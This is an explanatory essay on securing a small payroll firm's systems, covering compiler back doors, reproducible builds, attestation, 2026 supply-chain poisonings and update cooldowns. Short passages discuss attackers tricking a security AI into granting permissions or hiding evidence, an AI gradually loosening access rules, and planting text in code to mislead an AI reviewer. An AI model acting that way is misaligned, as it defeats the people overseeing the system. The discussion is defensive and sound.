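A new protection is also new software and may have flaws of its own. Mozilla used AI to find a way out of RLBox, the layer Firefox uses to confine third-party code libraries. The flaw was in the code that checks data as it leaves the confined area. An attacker who exploited it would have had roughly the same access as if RLBox weren't there, so the layer was still worth adding.

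Security software that can control the whole machine is riskier, because an intruder who takes it over gains powers they might not otherwise have had. Intruders compromised the security scanner Trivy, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage with no intruder involved.

In the earlier example, a fourth independent layer would cut the thief's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. But if that layer has full control of the firm's machines and, 0.5 per cent of the time, gives the thief a new way in, the total rises to about 0.5 per cent, five times what it was with three layers. The first layer on an unprotected system would be worth adding even with the same fault, because it reduces the risk far more.

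Zero trust has a risk of this kind too, because every request depends on the policy engine and the program that carries out its decisions. Rose and colleagues warn that an intruder who compromises these components could grant access to a hostile device, and that an outage could stop a whole organisation from working. The access rules are also useful to an attacker because they show which accounts can reach the most valuable data. Rose and colleagues recommend logging every change to these components and allowing access to the stored rules only from dedicated administrator accounts.

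Removing permissions adds much less code than installing another security product. If the portal doesn't need to read salaries, the firm can usually remove that access by changing a setting in software it already runs. The hard part is finding and maintaining the right settings for every program.

### Can AI keep permissions tight?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI could do much of that work. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), his example is SELinux, which controls exactly what each program on a Linux computer may do. He says it is so annoying to configure that hardly anyone outside the military uses it. This is an exaggeration, since Android phones use it with rules that their makers supply, but few small firms would write their own. Someone may have to write a hundred lines of permissions for one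 script, run the script, find out which permission was missing and try again. An AI system could repeat that cycle quickly and update the rules whenever the script changed.

Shlegeris also suggests that AI could review every command an employee types, or carry out risky administrative tasks so that fewer people need powerful accounts. He is mainly concerned with insiders at AI companies, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is not trying to undermine security. He is "very unsure" whether these methods would greatly reduce the overall risk.

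Readers of his post raised two important objections. One reader wrote that good access control requires someone to work out how to do a job with fewer permissions, not just to find the smallest set needed for the job as people now do it, and that employees resist changes that add steps. AI can write the new rules but can't make a hurried company accept them, though it may help if asking the AI is quicker than doing the task by hand.

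The other objection was that the security AI becomes a target. An attacker who tricks it might get it to grant permissions, hide evidence or lock out investigators. NIST's guide raised a similar concern in 2020, and added that software agents may face less rigorous identity checks than human administrators. Shlegeris acknowledges that such trickery is a crucial problem. He suggests limiting the AI's exposure to text that an attacker could have written, where possible, and notes that a spy inside a company may get caught on the first failed attempt.

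This problem is more serious if the AI approves requests as they arrive, because an attacker who fools it once gets in immediately. It is safer to have the AI draft the permissions, a person approve any that give new access, and the operating system enforce them. An attacker then has to get a bad rule past the reviewer as well. The reviewer should look especially for permissions that are too generous, because nobody complains about those. A rule that is too strict breaks the script and somebody notices, so an AI that only responds to failures will gradually loosen the rules. The firm can counter this by having the AI regularly remove permissions on a test copy and check whether the script still works.

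## How can a suspect machine be checked?

Layers of defence limit what an intruder can do with one of the payroll firm's laptops, but the firm still has to examine a laptop once an alarm raises the chance of compromise above the threshold for checking. That check relies on software, and if the intruder has altered the software too, the check may prove nothing. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how serious this problem can be.

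### A back door that is not in the source code

A *compiler* turns human-readable source code into an *executable*, a file of machine instructions that the processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing copy to build the next one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) used this dependence to hide a back door that no one could find by reading source code.

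He began with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want their compiler to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler translates \v to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

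A back door can survive in the same way:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that detects when someone is compiling the login program. It makes the login program accept a password that Thompson knows, as well as the user's real one.
2. He adds more code that detects when someone is compiling the compiler itself. It inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiles the altered source once and installs the result.
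4. He deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. If they use the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the installed compiler puts both additions back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force security review. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits it to Karger and Schell, who described it in 1974. Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he altered the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executables, to hide the back door. Wheeler reports that nobody ever detected it, but *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, says a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right,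 a small bug exposed an attack that reading the source code would not have revealed.

Criminals have also used compilers to spread malware. *Ken Thompson* (wiert.me, 2016) lists cases involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Thompson's attack works because the victims have only one compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer into a tested procedure that uses another one. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code S. Let T be a compiler that different people wrote. In the simplest case, where A's makers used S to build both A and the compiler that produced it, the procedure has three steps:

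1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, which gives another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, both do what S specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's back door, C will not contain it, so the two will differ.

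The procedure requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and T must be able to compile the language S is written in. Wheeler also advises first checking that A can reproduce itself from S. He found that this check often failed for innocent reasons, such as the maker not having recorded all its build settings.

The most important assumption is that nobody has corrupted A and T in the same way. T can be slow, and can even contain a back door, as long as the back door does not affect how T compiles S. The attacker doesn't know which compiler the defender will choose as T, so would have to put matching back doors in many compilers. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers or write a private one. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate back door.

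A match shows that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S to find out whether it is harmless. The method also needs the source code, which the makers of most commercial software do not publish. And a compromised operating system could supply a clean copy of A for the comparison while running a different one. Wheeler proposes shutting the system down and reading the file directly from storage. That defeats an altered operating system, but not altered firmware in the drive, as in Rescorla's example.

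### Rebuilding ordinary programs

Other programs can also hide code that isn't in their source, because most people install executables that somebody else compiled. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare the results. If an intruder has altered the official build machine, its file will differ from everyone else's.

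The most common obstacle is that many build tools write the current time into the file, so two builds differ even when neither has been tampered with. Debian, a free operating system, has spent more than a decade removing such differences. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 rebuilds matched for 97.2 per cent of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next version, and 95.6 per cent in its current one. The share was 82.7 per cent for the current version's security updates, a much smaller group. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project would block new packages that failed this test and existing packages that had stopped passing it. A follow-up from Debian (2026) allows exceptions.

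Coverage is much lower elsewhere. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, describes a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Only 15.4 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of another's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores harmless differences and could accept most of the remaining rebuilds whose source code matched. This makes the comparison more useful, but users have to trust the program to identify harmless differences correctly.

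These rates determine how strongly a mismatch suggests tampering. In Debian's next version, only about 3 per cent of packages fail to match their rebuilds, and nearly all of those are presumably clean. If a tampered package never matches, a mismatch is therefore about 36 times as likely for a tampered package as for a clean one, which is a likelihood ratio of 36. On PyPI, more than 80 per cent of rebuilds fail to match, so under the same assumption the ratio is only about 1.2 and a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering.

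Doing the comparison promptly also helps. Another study in the same report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. It could still rebuild 83 per cent of them, and 94 per cent of those were identical, or about 78 per cent overall. Most failures happened because a component the app needed was no longer available.

Debian users can already act on these comparisons with a tool, described in the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), that blocks the installation of a package unless a chosen number of independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they got the same file. An attacker would then have to corrupt several build machines, but those machines may share a fault. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper the June report summarises, point out that rebuilding with a compromised tool can reproduce the compromise without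 anyone noticing. For example, every rebuilder who used Thompson's compiler would get the same bad file.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Programmers can also replace a suspect compiler with one they build up from a program small enough to read in full. They use that program to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

The free operating system Guix could build more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes, according to its 2023 announcement, *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. *Please review the draft for January's report* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026) says that another system, NixOS, adopted a version of the same method in January 2026.

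*Trusting trust*, by the defence technology company Helsing, explains how the company's engineers checked a similar 256-byte program. The program only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes out the bytes they represent. In 121 separate checks, the engineers accounted for every byte and found nothing hidden. They used this program to build a tool that also understands labels, and after several more steps they had a small C compiler that could begin the series of builds leading to GCC. They also compared the early tools with independently written versions of the same programs. The review found some minor faults, such as tools that failed silently when an input file was missing, but no back doors.

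This removes the hiding place that Thompson used, but the chain still begins on an existing computer. Besides source code, the project still needed a processor with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a working copy of the Nix build tool, and the tiny starting program, according to Atemu (2026) in a NixOS developer chat. Another project, live-bootstrap, can start from a very small kernel instead of Linux and Nix, but it still needs the hardware. Some languages also remain outside the chain. Atemu and Ramses (2026), in *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, confirm that NixOS still starts its Rust compiler from a ready-made executable.

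All of this helps the people who produce software, but the payroll firm cannot rebuild Windows from 256 bytes. Even a perfect copy would not show what a particular laptop is running now.

### Asking a running machine what it started

An intruder who controls a laptop's operating system also controls what the laptop reports about itself. *Measured boot* addresses this problem by recording each piece of software before it runs.

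The record is in a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate part or built into the processor. When the laptop starts, a small piece of firmware calculates a hash of the next component, sends it to the TPM and then runs the component. That component does the same for the one after it, until the operating system is running. The TPM never lets software simply overwrite the record. It combines each new hash with the value already there:

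new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

A malicious component can add hashes to the TPM's record, but it cannot remove its own, which the TPM received before the component ran. The record resets only when the laptop restarts.

*Attestation* uses this record to produce a signed report of which software the machine started. A server sends the laptop a random number. The TPM signs that number and the recorded value with a key that it never releases, and the server compares the value with those it expects from approved software. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an earlier good report. The server also needs to know which TPM belongs to which laptop, or the intruder could forward the number to a clean machine and return that machine's report. The payroll firm could use such a server to block a laptop from the wages database until its report matches an approved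 value.

A laptop that sends a good report may still have an intruder. The approved software may contain a flaw, and exploiting it after the laptop has started does not change the record. Most attacks described so far would get past attestation this way. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, which measures the rest, so an intruder who can replace it can send the TPM false hashes. The small processors in the drive or keyboard may not appear in the record. The check also depends on the TPM's maker having designed the chip properly and kept its own signing keys safe.

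Attestation is therefore most useful against an intruder who changes the startup software to survive a restart. An intruder who does not change it has to break in again after each restart, or leave something in a part of the laptop that the record does not cover.

### Looking at the chip itself

Thompson warned in 1984 that a well-installed back door in a processor's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". A back door in the circuits would be at least as hard to find. Wheeler considered applying his comparison to chips but saw several difficulties. Two untampered copies of a chip have small physical defects in different places, so they never match exactly. Manufacturers often alter a design before making the chip, and may not let even the designers see the final layout. Inspecting one chip also doesn't show whether the next one from the same factory is safe.

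In 2023 the hardware engineer Andrew Huang described a partial solution that owners could use themselves. Because silicon is transparent to some infrared light, they can photograph a chip's circuits through its back, without removing it from the device, using an infrared lamp and a lightly modified digital camera. This works only if the packaging leaves the back of the chip exposed. The pictures show the chip's main blocks but not its individual transistors, so they can rule out a large extra circuit but not a small change. Huang suggests combining them with tests that the chip runs on itself, because a circuit that could fake the results would probably be large enough to see.

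Huang also designed a handheld device, Precursor, around a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after buying it. Someone who tampers with the chip at the factory does not know where the owner will later put the sensitive parts. Wheeler's defender has a similar advantage in choosing T after the attacker has acted.

### Checks in order of cost

The payroll firm won't be photographing silicon. It has five more practical options, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

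**Records held elsewhere can reveal some intrusions.** From a phone, the bookkeeper can check the bank's list of payments and the email provider's list of recent logins and forwarding rules. This takes minutes and can expose a thief or a stray AI agent that has already moved money or data. It will probably miss a spy who has only read files, or a thief who is waiting until wages are due.

A specialist can **examine the laptop from a second computer** by taking out the drive, reading it there and comparing the system files with the maker's published hashes. Malware that relies on the suspect operating system to hide files can't hide them this time, because that system isn't running. This defeats most criminals' attempts at concealment, but not malware in the drive's firmware. Malware that exists only in the laptop's working memory disappears when the power goes off, so the specialist should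 copy the memory first.

**Reinstalling from known media.** The firm erases the drive and installs the system from a copy that it downloaded and verified on a different computer. This removes ordinary malware even if no scan could find it, so it works against much more skilled intruders than a scan does, unless they have reached the firmware. The firm should restore documents from backup but reinstall programs from their makers. It also needs to close the route the intruder used, or an automated attack may return within hours.

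**Changing credentials from a clean device.** A thief who has copied the firm's passwords no longer needs the laptop. The firm has to replace the passwords, end every open login session and cancel any access keys stored on the machine, as a company in Hugging Face's position has to do on a much larger scale. With sixty clients' accounts involved, this could take longer than the reinstall. The firm should change its bank and email passwords as soon as it suspects a theft, without waiting for the reinstall. It should use a clean phone, because the thief would also get any new passwords typed on the suspect laptop.

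**Replacing the laptop** defeats an intruder who has altered the old one's firmware or added a chip to it. It does not help against someone who can tamper with the maker's whole production line. An intelligence agency might also intercept a delivery addressed to the firm, which is a reason to buy the replacement from an ordinary shop. Replacement would be excessive after a routine malware alert, but it might be reasonable if the firm learned that a foreign agency had been targeting the client that supplies the weapons manufacturer.

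### Where can the checking stop?

Each of these checks relies on something the firm has not checked. A reinstall relies on the computer that downloaded the installer, and a new laptop relies on its factory. In *Very cool*, paulj (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, argues that building everything from a tiny program confirms Thompson's point rather than refuting it, because most people lack the skill or time to do it. That is fair if the aim is to trust only what you have made yourself, but nobody achieves that aim.

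A more realistic aim is to ensure that an attacker would have to corrupt several unrelated things for a deception to succeed. Wheeler's method does this with compilers, and the payroll firm does it by comparing the laptop's record of a payment with the bank's. The firm can stop checking when only attackers outside its threat model could still deceive it, or when the next check would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose a reinstalled laptop still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding something in its firmware. Buying a new laptop would be worthwhile to protect $50 million, but not $50,000.

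AI could greatly reduce the work involved in some of these checks. Firmware and other executables are slow and tedious for people to read, so most go unread. A model could read them in bulk, and Helsing already describes its method as starting from something that a person and their AI agent can read completely. Models could also track down the stray timestamps that stop builds from matching, or write a new compiler to serve as T. In both cases, a very simple program can do the final test, a bit-for-bit comparison. If the model makes a mistake, the comparison will almost certainly fail and somebody will investigate. To produce a false match, the model would have to introduce the same back door that the attacker did.

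A model's assessment that some firmware is clean is much weaker evidence, because no simple program can confirm it. An attacker with access to the same model can keep revising a back door until the model stops flagging it, or plant text in the code to mislead the model. If the suspected intruder is itself an AI agent, a copy of the same model is a poor choice for the inspection, since it may miss the same things. The firm can still use the model to decide what a person should examine first, and treat anything the model flags as a lead to confirm. If the model flags nothing, that is about as informative as a clean scan.

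## Should software updates be installed at once or held back?

When the payroll firm reinstalls the programs on a suspect laptop, it has to choose a version of each. An old version may have a flaw that attackers already know how to exploit. A new one carries the risk of *poisoning*, in which an intruder slips malicious code into a release before it reaches users. If the firm waits a few days before installing an update, other people have time to find any malicious code, but attackers also have more time to use the old flaw. The firm faces the same choice whenever an update arrives for any of its machines.

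### How quickly do attackers use a published fix?

AI can help attackers quickly turn a published fix into a working attack. The Linux exploit mentioned earlier took about a day. Owners may have little time to install a fix. On 21 October 2026 the project behind PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Five days later the US agency CISA added both to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Head Topics' *October Cyberattacks Highlight Supply Chain Risks in Cloud and AI Infrastructure*. The attacks may have begun well before then. Several organisations took their PHP websites offline until they could install the fixes. An owner who waited a week to install them would have left the server open to attack for two days after CISA's warning.

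One case isn't enough to establish a typical delay, and nothing published about these two flaws shows that AI wrote the attacks. But if AI can produce an exploit in a day, the owner of an internet-facing server can no longer assume that attackers will need weeks, even if not every attack involves AI.

### Five poisoned releases

Attackers also put malicious code into several widely used programs in 2026. One of the first was Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run automatically on their own code. A criminal group called TeamPCP released a malicious version on 19 March. According to a timeline by the blogger Robert, it appeared at about 17:43 UTC, and Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, removed it at about 20:38.

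Aqua Security had discovered an earlier break-in and started replacing its passwords and keys, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) explains that the attacker could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones. Even after the March clean-up, Aqua found that the attacker had got back in.

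The poisoned scanner then led to the poisoning of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models and so often holds the keys to its users' AI accounts. LiteLLM's release system ran whichever version of Trivy was current. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malicious Trivy stole the key LiteLLM used to publish its Python packages on PyPI. TeamPCP used that key to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, and PyPI blocked them about 46 minutes later. LiteLLM's own summary, copied in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, also traces the attack to Trivy.

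People and automated systems downloaded the two versions 46,996 times in those 46 minutes, according to a count from Daniel Hnyk that Willison (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Hack*. The number of victims is uncertain, because one automated system may download a package many times. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package at any time during a period of more than five hours, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*.

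A week later an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios, a library that programs use to request data over the web and that 174,000 other packages depend on. The attacker had taken over the lead maintainer's computer by deceiving him. The deception involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to the project's post-mortem, as relayed in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026). Anyone who installed either version also got a program that gave the attacker remote control of their computer. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) found that the attack worked for about three hours.

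LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March attack. It signed its packages for Docker, a system for distributing ready-to-run software, and let only an account tied to one office laptop publish new versions. On 21 October, attackers who had stolen access to three engineers' accounts compromised LiteLLM again. They used one account to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the malicious package had a valid signature, and that the team had loosened its release rules that week so that two engineers could send customers fixes every day.

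LiteLLM's developers suspect that the attackers started by exploiting a recently patched flaw in one of the project's internet-facing servers. If so, outdated software on that server helped them add malicious code to a new release.

Eight days later, an intruder put a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the marketplace of Cursor, a program for writing software. The intruder used a stolen Cursor credential, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident*. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), citing Cursor's statement, reports that the copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users.

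As soon as the editor loaded the extension, its malicious code tried to let the attacker log in over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. The attempt failed on most Windows and Mac computers because it needed administrator rights that the extension lacked. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," said Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

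| Poisoned release | Date in 2026 | How long users could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 19 March | about 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, two versions | 24 March | about 46 minutes |
| Axios, two versions | 31 March | about 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, one version | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, about 2½ hours through Docker |
| Claude Code extension, two versions | 29 October | about 11 hours |

Anyone who waited a day before installing these releases would have avoided all five. That is strong evidence for waiting, but the table includes only malicious releases that somebody found. An attack that was harder to detect could have lasted longer and might still be unknown.

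Removing a poisoned release does not undo the harm to people who installed it. In August 2025 attackers released poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building software, which stayed available for a little over five hours. An employee at one company opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, which triggered an update and ran malicious code that stole a key to the employee's GitHub account. Within 72 hours, according to The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026), the intruders had full control of the company's cloud systems. They copied its files and destroyed some of the servers its business ran on.

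### When does waiting pay?

An *update cooldown* is a deliberate wait between the release of a software version and its installation. A small model shows when it is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a release is poisoned, *F* the share of poisonings that other people find within *t* days, and *e* the daily chance that someone exploits the old version during the wait. If a poisoned update and an exploited flaw would do equal damage, waiting pays when:

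*q* × *F* > *t* × *e*

The left side is the poisoning risk that the firm avoids by waiting, and the right side is the risk it takes on by keeping the old version. Suppose 1 release in 10,000 is poisoned and other people find 95 per cent of poisonings within seven days. Waiting a week then lowers the firm's overall risk only if *e* is below 0.0001 × 0.95 / 7, or about 1.4 in 100,000.

Most businesses face a low daily risk of intrusion. In the UK government's survey, about 1 business in 100 reported an outsider in its files or networks over a year, or about 2.7 in 100,000 per day. At that level of risk, waiting a week to install an update is worthwhile if the flaws it fixes account for less than about half of the business's total risk of intrusion. That is probably true of a single update to an accounting program, but probably not of an urgent fix to an exposed server.

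The next table uses invented daily chances for three updates the payroll firm might receive.

| Update | Daily chance of exploitation | Risk added by waiting a week | Poisoning risk avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features, no security fixes | none | none | 0.95 in 10,000 | Wait |
| Fix for a minor flaw in an office program | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 in 10,000 | 0.95 in 10,000 | Wait |
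| Fix for a flaw in the timesheet portal that attackers are using | 1 in 1,000 | 70 in 10,000 | 0.95 in 10,000 | Install now |

In the last row, the decision hardly depends on the exact numbers, because the poisoning rate would have to be more than 70 times higher before the firm should wait a week to patch the portal.

A shorter wait may be better than either extreme. Suppose people find 80 per cent of poisonings on the first day and another 15 per cent over the next six. Waiting the first day is worthwhile if the daily chance of exploitation is below 8 in 100,000. Waiting the other six is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.25 in 100,000, because people find far fewer poisonings on each of those days. If the chance is between these two figures, the firm should wait one day and then install. Nobody has measured how quickly people find poisoned updates in general, but these five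 releases suggest that the first day matters most for the kinds that people find at all.

The two kinds of attack may also do unequal damage. A poisoned coding tool can steal every key on a developer's laptop, which might do ten times as much damage as an attack through the flaw that the update fixes. The threshold for a week's wait then rises tenfold, to about 14 in 100,000. So a developer has more reason to delay routine updates to a coding tool than a receptionist has to delay those to a calendar.

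The least certain number in the model is the chance that a release is poisoned. Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, up 37 per cent from the year before, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. But that count does not show how many were updates to programs people already used, or how many clean releases there were for each bad one. The rate surely also varies between publishers. If only 1 release in a million of a phone's operating system is poisoned, waiting a week is worthwhile only when the daily chance of exploitation is below 1.4 in 10 million, so the owner is better off installing nearly every security fix for that phone straight away.

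### Routine releases and urgent fixes

The model supports holding back routine releases but quickly installing fixes to any software that takes input from strangers, including browsers as well as servers. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a similar approach for coding tools, with a short review period or gradual rollout for new versions and a faster route for verified, urgent security fixes.

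An attacker who knows about the faster route could label a poisoned release as urgent, so before using that route the firm should look for confirmation from a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as CISA's catalogue. It can also check whether the release matches the project's public source code, and a reproducible build would make this comparison more exact. In March, the poisoned LiteLLM releases had no matching versions on the project's official code page, as The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* notes.

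If the payroll firm can't verify a fix quickly, it can switch off the exposed service, as some owners of PHP websites did. It could close its timesheet portal for an afternoon and ask clients to send their hours another way. Switching off a service would be much harder for a hospital or an online shop.

An urgent update can look routine, because a project may fix a serious flaw without announcing it. Few attackers used to have time to search every ordinary update for such fixes, but an AI system can compare the old and new code of thousands of programs. As this becomes cheaper, delaying some routine-looking releases will become riskier, and software makers will need to say clearly which releases contain security fixes.

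### What the wait has to cover

A program's good history is weak evidence that its next update is safe. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes an extension for code editors that was harmless when it first appeared on 31 October 2025. By the next day it showed 14,000 downloads, a number its author may have inflated, and then an update added the malware. Any waiting period has to restart with each version, because a firm that waited a week before first installing the extension but accepted later versions automatically would still be exposed to the next malicious one.

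An old version number can also point to new code. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it changed existing version labels to point to malicious code, so projects that requested a familiar version could receive it. Projects that specified the version by its hash were safe, according to the advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*.

Developers call this kind of fixed choice *pinning*. It protected people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker package in March, because LiteLLM had pinned the components in it. But 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not pin it in a way that would have kept the bad versions out. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone changes the pin.

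### Poison that outlasts a week

Some attacks stay hidden for much longer than any normal cooldown. In 2024 an attacker using the name Jia Tan put a back door in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The attacker had spent about two years helping with the project and earning its maintainer's trust. The first malicious version came out in late February. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it about five weeks later after noticing that SSH logins took half a second longer than usual.

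Waiting a week would not have protected anyone from that version of xz, but waiting much longer did. The back door reached several test and fast-moving versions of Linux, while the most widely used stable ones had not yet adopted the new xz. Those systems can wait because their maintainers take important security fixes from new releases and add them to the older versions they already use. This reduces both the danger of going without fixes and the risk of installing malicious code, but somebody has to do the extra work.

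The SolarWinds attack lasted even longer. Intruders altered updates to Orion, a program that companies use to manage their networks, and SolarWinds began sending out the signed, malicious updates in March 2020. The attack did not become public until December. Under the model's assumptions, a wait of about 270 days would have been worthwhile only if the daily chance of exploitation was below about 0.04 in 100,000, even if it had kept out every poisoned update.

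The SolarWinds malware also stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders. If cooldowns become common, other attackers can likewise write malware that does nothing until most users have installed it. A reviewer who reads the code may still find it, but users watching for strange behaviour will see none during the wait. Against such attacks, a company depends more on the layers that limit what a poisoned program can reach.

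### Updates that are simply broken

An update can cause widespread damage even with no attacker involved. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

A *staged release* would have prevented most of this. The maker sends an update to a small share of machines and checks that they still work before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay does little harm even for security software, whose data files describe new attacks and lose value if they arrive days late.

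Some customers had chosen to hold back new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but that setting did not apply to its data files. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control over them. Other companies should check what their own update delays cover, because a data file can stop a program just as new code can.

### If everybody waits

The obvious objection to cooldowns is that they depend on other people not using them. Callum McMahon, the researcher who first raised the alarm about LiteLLM in March, found the malware because it had caused havoc on his own computer. The 2025 Nx attack came to light quickly because so many people used the tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. If everyone had waited a week, both discoveries might have come a week later.

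However, a malicious release can be discovered before it harms anyone. Snyk, a security company, reports that Microsoft's marketplace removed one malicious extension a few seconds after it was published. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic checks on new extensions in the foundation's marketplace before users can install them. A maintainer may also notice a release that nobody on the project made. Marketplaces and maintainers can do all of this during a cooldown.

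Ordinary early users are also less useful for spotting bad updates than they seem. The poisoned LiteLLM was downloaded about a thousand times a minute, and many of those downloads probably came from automated systems that nobody was watching. AI may be adding to this problem. Google's threat researchers say that AI assistants have sped up software development and probably reduced the scrutiny that developers give to other people's packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

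A few closely watched test machines could help detect more malicious updates than thousands of unwatched ones. A large company can install each new release immediately on an isolated computer that holds only decoy passwords, and raise an alarm if the program tries to read them or contact an unfamiliar server. Companies that share their findings can protect everyone who is waiting to install the update, including small firms that can't run such tests.

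The objection still has some force, because widespread waiting would probably delay some discoveries. If it cut the share of poisonings found within a week from 95 to 50 per cent, the threshold for a week's wait would fall from about 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000. The payroll firm should still hold back a release that only adds features, but it would have less reason to delay one that fixes a flaw.

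## What does too much suspicion cost?

Holding back a routine update is almost no burden on the payroll firm, because nobody has to do anything during the wait. Most other precautions take up somebody's time, which is easy to overlook. Too much suspicion can also lead people to work around the rules or spend years looking for an intruder who may not exist.

### The price of a minute a day

Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) compares the time security advice takes with the time it could save. Experts often told users to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. If that takes a minute a day, it takes each user 365 minutes a year. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours dealing with the consequences, which averages 2.22 minutes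 a year across all users. Even if the advice worked perfectly, following it would therefore take about 164 times as much time as it saved.

He also made the comparison in dollars. About 180 million American adults were online, and he valued their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. A minute a day from all of them was worth $15.9 billion a year, while phishing losses were about $60 million. Customers bore little of that loss because banks usually refunded it.

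These figures are 17 years old, and AI has made convincing phishing emails easier to write. But the share of users who fall victim is far below the break-even rate. Counting time alone, the minute a day would break even only if about 61 per cent of users fell victim every year. If each victim also lost $1,000 that no bank refunded, the break-even rate would still be about 8 per cent.

Herley was just as doubtful about certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all came from honest sites with an expired or badly configured certificate, while phishing sites had either no certificate or a valid one. A warning was therefore evidence against phishing, with a likelihood ratio below 1. The warnings are meant to catch a different attack, in which a hostile router impersonates a site.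 Because they may deter people from trying this attack, Herley did not want browsers to abandon certificates.

He accepted that most advice does some good, and he did not want users to ignore all of it. He asked the people who give it to rank it, drop what is out of date, and weigh its benefits against the time it takes users. At the time, the US government's tips for ordinary users ran to 51 items, each at least a page long.

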